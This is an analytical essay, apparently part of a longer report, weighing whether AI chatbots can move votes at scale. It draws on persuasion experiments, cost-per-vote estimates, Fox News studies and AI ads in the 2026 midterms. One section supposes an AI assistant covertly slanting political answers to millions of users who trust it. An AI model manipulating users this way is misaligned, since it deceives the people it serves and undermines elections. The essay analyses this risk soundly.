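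The experiments could understate how persuasive AI can be. Nearly all of them measured a single conversation, and people who use a chatbot every day might come to trust it more than they would a stranger. The 2026 conversations also ended in May, so they did not test models released since then.

The comparison between AI and people is more reliable than the estimated size of either effect, because both faced the same participants under the same conditions. But the AI's advantage may not be the same outside the study. The AI outperformed people by writing messages of nearly 300 words to participants who were paid to read them. With an unpaid voter who reads only the first two sentences of each reply, its performance would be closer to that of the slowed-down AI, which did no better than a well-coached debater.

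## Whether an AI could reach enough voters to matter

Researchers paid the people in these experiments to sit down and talk. A campaign has to find people who will talk to its chatbot for nothing, or pay them itself, and how many it finds matters as much as how persuasive the chatbot is:

votes gained = people reached × effect per person

A chatbot that wins an extra 5% of the 10,000 people it talks to would gain 500 votes, while a video that wins an extra 0.05% of its 10 million viewers would gain 5,000.

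### Reach varies more than persuasiveness

The December 2025 essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that research has focused too much on how persuasive messages are and too little on how many people see them. Successful online content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. An average message that reaches a huge audience will therefore usually have more effect than a very persuasive one that reaches a typical audience.

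The best of a thousand campaign advertisements would be a little over twice as persuasive as an average one, and even the AI in the 2026 contest had only about three times the effect of an ordinary person.

Covert foreign campaigns before the 2026 midterms produced plenty of content but reached few readers. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* describes a Russian operation that put out more than 150,000 posts on X and used over 1,000 automated accounts to boost them. Three China-linked groups of accounts drew most of their attention from within their own circles. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that an operation first has to reach people, and that most small ones fail to. The operations that investigators catch may be the clumsier ones, but AI had made text almost free and that evidently didn't bring these campaigns an audience.

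The argument has limits. The formula multiplies the number of people reached by how persuasive the message is, so an actor whose audience is already fixed, such as a president giving a televised address, can gain only by being more persuasive. It also matters who is reached. Much of the political advertising on Facebook in 2020 went to people who already supported the advertiser, and reaching more of them would have changed few minds. Finally, differences between existing messages don't show how persuasive a message could be.

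Skill still matters if the essay's main point is right, because getting attention takes skill as well as money and luck. If audience size varies a hundredfold while persuasiveness varies twofold, a talented strategist should probably work on reaching more people. Experiments that guarantee every participant sees the message can't measure skill at getting attention.

### The price of a conversation

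In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the cost of both halves of the formula. They first compared chatbots running on two versions of Claude with videos that argued for the same policies. Only the first of their two experiments, on college tuition for illegal immigrants, included a follow-up survey. In that experiment, the chatbot and the video each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and the effect was about 5 points five weeks later. Chen and colleagues used the 5-point effect for both methods and counted each extra supporter as a vote, although they had measured support for a policy, not a candidate.

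For the video, they asked campaign practitioners what it costs to show people a YouTube advertisement that they can't skip. The answer was about $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents each. They also asked 12 experts how much of the effect in a survey would survive when people saw the advertisement in ordinary life. The answers ran from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues chose the lowest, 1%, which cuts the effect from 5 points to 0.05 points. The cost per vote is then

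$0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100

The researchers considered three ways to recruit people to talk to the chatbot. They ran one advertisement on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat and another that offered $1 for doing so, and they calculated the cost of hiring people on Prolific, a website for survey participants. They assumed that a conversation would have its full 5-point effect.

| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per vote |
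|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

The chatbots look cheaper than the video, but few people would talk to them. The advertisement offering $1 reached 8,253 people, of whom 102 wrote at least one message and 73 wrote at least two. A single message is hardly a conversation, and if only the 73 count, the cost per vote rises from $53 to about $73. If the advertisement reached 130 million Americans, roughly half of all adults, and worked equally well on them, it would produce about 1.1 million real conversations and 57,000 votes. Prolific had only about 110,000 active American users, so talking to all of them would yield 5,500 votes.

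Chen and colleagues conclude that ordinary advertising is much easier to scale. Their own figures support this less clearly, since they attribute only 21,000 votes to a month of YouTube advertising to 42 million people. But a campaign can run a video again the next month, whereas most people willing to talk to a political chatbot will probably answer the first invitation. The 57,000 votes would also be spread across the country. Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin have about 9% of the population, so their share would be around 5,000, far fewer than the 39,000 switched votes that would have changed the 2016 result.

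### One discount for the video and none for the chatbot

The comparison depends on Chen and colleagues' explicit choice to keep 1% of the video's survey effect and 100% of the chatbot's. They meant the 1% to be conservative about advertising, but it favours the chatbot when the two methods are compared. The table shows the results of other choices.

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Video | Chatbot, unpaid recruits | Chatbot, recruits paid $1 | Chatbot, Prolific |
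|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $74 | $53 | $48 |
| 14% | $7 | $526 | $377 | $341 |
| 1% | $100 | $7,360 | $5,280 | $4,780 |

The published comparison uses the bottom row for the video and the top row for the chatbots. Applying the experts' median of 14% to the video alone gives a cost of about $7 per vote, far less than for any chatbot. Applying it to both gives a cost of $526 per vote from unpaid recruits.

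Using the same discount for both probably underrates chatbots. Someone who types replies is paying attention, while someone waiting for a YouTube clip may be looking at something else. But a conversation with an unpaid recruit costs 74 times as much as a view of the video, so it must have at least 74 times the effect to be the better buy. If videos keep 1% of their survey effect, chatbots would have to keep about 74% of theirs. If videos keep 14%, chatbots would be the worse buy even if they kept their full effect. Chen and colleagues read the transcripts and found signs that people on Prolific were more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than those who came from Meta, which suggests that chatbots lose some of their effect outside a survey.

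None of these figures is a good estimate of what a real vote costs. Seven dollars is far below the roughly $200 per vote that Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw estimated for a Senate race, partly because opinions on policies are easier to change than votes. The model is useful for comparing the two methods, but the comparison supports few conclusions without knowing how much of a chatbot's effect lasts.

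It is also a little out of date. The chatbots that Chen and colleagues tested in August 2025 moved opinion on the tuition question about one and a half times as much as a video did. A chatbot would therefore have to become about 49 times as persuasive, rather than 74 times, to match the video for the same money. Of the $3.68 that a conversation cost, $3.63 went on advertising and 5 cents on running the model, so a cheaper model would save almost nothing. If people started the conversation themselves, it would cost only 5 cents, the same as a view of the video, and a persuasive chatbot could easily beat the video.

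### Assistants people already consult

Hundreds of millions of people start conversations with AI systems on their own. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users for six leading chatbots in March 2025, and OpenAI alone claimed 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. These figures are worldwide and cover every kind of use. Still, whoever decides how such an assistant answers political questions does not have to pay to recruit people to talk to it.

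Suppose 60 million American voters ask one assistant something political during a campaign, and a slant in its answers wins an extra 0.1% of them for one candidate. That is 60,000 votes, slightly more than Chen and colleagues' advertisement would gain by reaching half the country's adults. An extra 0.5% would be 300,000 votes. In their later paper, Chen and colleagues warn that people increasingly treat AI systems as authorities on elections, and that someone who gained control of these systems could use that dependence for mass persuasion. This route matters most for premise 4 because an AI trying to influence voters might already be the assistant they were asking.

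The estimate of the effect per person is the weak part of the calculation. In the experiments, models wrote hundreds of words for one side to people who had agreed to a discussion. An assistant that did this to everyone who asked where to vote would soon attract news coverage. A slight slant would be harder to notice, but it should also persuade less. Journalists and rival companies can look for it by asking the assistant the same questions and comparing the answers, though this is harder if the assistant adapts its answers to each user. None of the experiments discussed so far measured how a slight, undeclared slant in everyday answers affects votes, so any estimate of that effect is a guess.

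### What control of a television channel was worth

Cable television offers a human precedent for controlling a channel that people choose to use. Between October 1996 and November 2000, cable companies in about a fifth of American towns added the conservative Fox News channel. *The Fox News effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared 9,256 towns and estimated that the channel raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. This is the source of the half-point gain that Spenkuch and Toniatti cite. Chance largely determined which towns got the channel, once the researchers allowed for the towns' other characteristics. Republicans also gained in Senate races, so the effect went beyond one presidential candidate.

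Half a point across a whole town is a large effect if only some people there watched. To express it per viewer, researchers use the *persuasion rate*, the share of people who do something after exposure to a message among those who would not have done it otherwise. It is roughly

persuasion rate = rise in vote share ÷ (extra share of people exposed × share who would not have voted that way anyway)

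Suppose Fox's arrival raises the Republican vote in a town by 0.5 points, and half the town would have voted Republican anyway. If an extra 20% of the town was exposed to Fox, the persuasion rate is 0.005 ÷ (0.2 × 0.5), or 5%. If only an extra 4% was exposed, the rate is 25%. DellaVigna and Kaplan's estimates therefore range from 3 to 28%, depending on how they measure the audience. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018) points out that their approximation can even exceed 100%, which is impossible for a share of people. The rise in the vote is therefore much more trustworthy than any estimate of how many viewers Fox persuaded.

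Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, used the channel's position in the cable line-up instead. People watch a channel more if it has a convenient number, and the numbers had no visible connection with the local characteristics that predict viewing and voting. They were also unrelated to how much satellite subscribers watched the same channels, as we would expect if the numbers did not reflect local tastes. Where a better position led people to watch Fox for an extra 2.5 minutes a week, the Republican vote share among them was 0.3 percentage points higher.

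Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model of how people choose news and how the news changes their views over several years. In that model, according to the Niskanen Center, Fox added nearly 4 points to George W. Bush's vote in 2004 and more than 6 points to John McCain's in 2008. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that the effects were larger than he and Martin had expected. These estimates are much less certain than the 0.3 points, because they depend on the model being right far outside the range of the natural experiment. If the effect rose in proportion to viewing, 6 points would take an extra 50 minutes a week, 20 times the difference that the line-up produced.

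Even so, the two studies are good evidence that a channel people use for years can move far more votes than a few weeks of advertising. They also suggest limits on how much a slanted assistant could achieve. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that Fox would have had more viewers if it had been much more centrist, so its owners gave up some reach by making it as conservative as it was. An assistant that pushed a party's line would presumably lose users too, particularly those it most needed to persuade. DellaVigna and Kaplan could not tell whether the effect was permanent or would fade as viewers learned to allow for the channel's bias.

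### Whether repeated contact adds up

An assistant can talk to the same person every day, which no canvasser can do. How much this adds to its influence depends on whether the effects of the conversations accumulate. In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of a conversation's effect on policy opinions remained after a month. If later conversations worked as well as the first and all of them faded at that rate, weekly conversations would build up to about five times the effect of one, and daily conversations to more than 30 times. Daily conversations that each moved someone 10 points on a 100-point scale would then move her more than 300 points in total, which is impossible. Later conversations must therefore add less, at least on the same subject, but this calculation doesn't show how much less.

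In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) tested whether a second piece of partisan news adds to the effect of the first. In 2017 they surveyed 7,393 people and showed some of them short articles for or against legalizing marijuana, either once or in two successive weeks. They then ran two experiments on breaking up large technology companies. The effect of a single article or video clip could last for a week, but they could not establish whether a second one added anything. They calculate that detecting the difference between two such small effects would take an unrealistic number of people.

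Earlier studies have found mixed results on whether repeating a message adds to its effect. One found that a second dose of like-minded news had a further but smaller effect, and another found that repetition added nothing. *What Happens When Messages Are Repeated?*, an older experiment with 193 students, predicted that moderate repetition would move attitudes further but that more would move them back, because listeners grow bored or feel pressured. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that repeated messages about climate change raised support for action among people well disposed towards scientific authority and lowered it among those who weren't. By contrast, Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025) argue in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* that repeated exposure to similarly biased online content can produce increasingly large shifts in voting preferences.

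*How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a five-month field experiment that comes closer to the way people use an assistant. The researchers recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 before the 2024 election and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive video creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. Some of the creators mostly made political videos, while others made videos about subjects such as food or fashion and only occasionally touched on policy. Other groups of participants received text messages, received nothing, or followed creators who avoided politics.

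Followers of both the political and the mostly non-political creators moved about 0.1 standard deviations to the left in their policy views, relative to followers of creators who posted no political content. Those who followed the political creators were also several percentage points more likely to say they had voted for Kamala Harris, though turnout didn't change. Part of the gap arose because the comparison group became more conservative, perhaps from spending more time on platforms where conservative content was doing well. But the effects were larger than those of most campaign contact, and they occurred in one of the most heavily contested elections in recent memory.

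The mostly non-political creators made far fewer political videos, so each one probably had a much larger effect, and their followers found them more informative and trustworthy. The effects were largest among people who felt most connected to the creators they followed. An AI assistant that is useful for other things, and that people have come to trust, might have a similar advantage when politics comes up.

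Chmel and colleagues also had trouble getting people to watch. They got most of the viewing by offering participants $20 for each of nine quizzes about the creators' non-political videos. Just recommending the creators raised viewing modestly. If each participant earned the full $180 and became 5 percentage points more likely to vote for Harris, each additional vote would have cost $3,600. A campaign pays nothing for people who follow a creator because they like her, but it can't choose who those people are.

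Data on repeated conversations with AI are starting to appear. *Talk2AI* (2026) collects persuasive conversations with 770 Italian adults. Each had four sessions, which is still very few compared with a year of daily use.

### Distrust, rules and rivals

Voters may object to hearing from a machine. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to name an issue that mattered to them, then described a campaign on the other side that wanted to talk to them about it. They randomly varied whether the campaign used a person or an AI chatbot, and whether it wanted to inform or persuade.

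People rated contact by AI as less acceptable, by 0.58 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and 0.55 in Britain. They were more inclined to avoid the campaign in future and thought worse of the organization behind it. But they were no less willing to take part. The difference was 0.02 points in one country and −0.03 in the other, and the experiment was large enough to detect a difference of more than about 0.2. This fits Chen and colleagues' 2025 finding that a chatbot that said it was an AI persuaded people just as well as one that claimed to be human.

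So distrust doesn't seem to keep people out of a conversation or protect them once they are in it. It may hurt the sponsor later, and if many campaigns use chatbots and voters learn to avoid them, every campaign will find it harder to get voters to talk to its chatbot again. However, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured reactions to a short description, and what people say about an imaginary invitation is a poor guide to whether they will accept a real one. A warning may protect people better than a label. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants read a general warning before talking with a model meant to change their minds, and the warning helped them resist.

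Current rules only partly limit the use of AI to persuade voters. About 30 American states have laws on deepfakes in campaign advertisements, and not all of them require a disclaimer, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. These laws deal with faked pictures and voices and would not cover a chatbot that argued honestly for a candidate. The models rarely refuse to argue for a candidate. In their 2025 experiments with newer models, Chen and colleagues recorded only one conversation in which a model refused to argue for its assigned side. AI companies can also watch for campaigns that misuse their systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta set up election units after the federal government cut back its own election protection teams in 2025, although Meta and other social media companies had also shrunk their platform safety teams.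 Saifuddin Ahmed told CNA that it was too early to say whether the safeguards had worked.

Both parties can rent the same model, copy each other's instructions and buy the same advertisements, so any advantage from these should mostly cancel out. An assistant with a billion users is harder to match, because a party couldn't build one between June and November. Competition could still limit the assistant's owner, since people can switch to another assistant and companies with different slants would partly offset each other. This check would be weak if one assistant dominated or if several ran on the same underlying model.

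### AI in the 2026 midterms

The 2026 midterms were the first in which American campaigns spent heavily on AI-made advertisements. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified close to 300 of them and estimated that they cost more than $187 million, up from about $50,000 in 2024. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. In Michigan, Mike Rogers's campaign showed the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed plotting inside a Trojan horse, and El-Sayed won the Senate seat. In Texas, Ken Paxton's campaign released a fake video of James Talarico drawing on a Bible with a crayon, and Talarico also won.

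Strategists who spoke to NHPR thought the advertisements had made little difference, and one suggested that many were too absurd to work. A voter in Dallas remembered thinking that what he saw was "so clearly fake" but couldn't recall any details. These impressions are reasonable but may be wrong, because practitioners are bad at judging which messages persuade, and an advertisement can influence people who later forget it. The election results can't settle the matter either. Paxton's supporters had also used AI to show John Cornyn, his rival for the Republican nomination, dancing with a Democratic congresswoman. Paxton won that primary, but he might have won without it.

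To measure the effect of the advertisements, we would need to know how the same candidates would have done without them. The president's party bought nearly all of them, in a year when conditions strongly favoured its opponents. The results could have looked the same even if AI-made advertisements were as effective as ordinary ones. At $200 per net vote, $187 million would gain about 935,000 votes across all races. The Democrats won the House vote by 14 points, which would be a lead of about 15 million if 110 million people voted. A small effect, whether helpful or harmful, would not be detectable in such a result.

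The midterms are even weaker evidence about conversational AI. These advertisements used pictures and videos made more cheaply with AI, but they reached people in the usual way. Chatbots had an advantage in the experiments because they answered questions and supplied dozens of facts on request, which the advertisements didn't do.

Campaigns can also use AI to hold conversations by text message. To test whether these conversations change votes, a campaign could send everyone the same opening message, then randomly assign the people who reply to discuss either the election or something else. The test compares only people who reply because they are likely to differ from those who ignore a campaign's texts. For the same reason, a company's report that most people who chatted with its system ended up supporting the client would prove little. Detecting an effect of 2 percentage points on the vote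 would take about 20,000 replies. If people answered as rarely as they did on Meta, where fewer than 1% wrote more than once, the campaign would have to contact more than two million voters.
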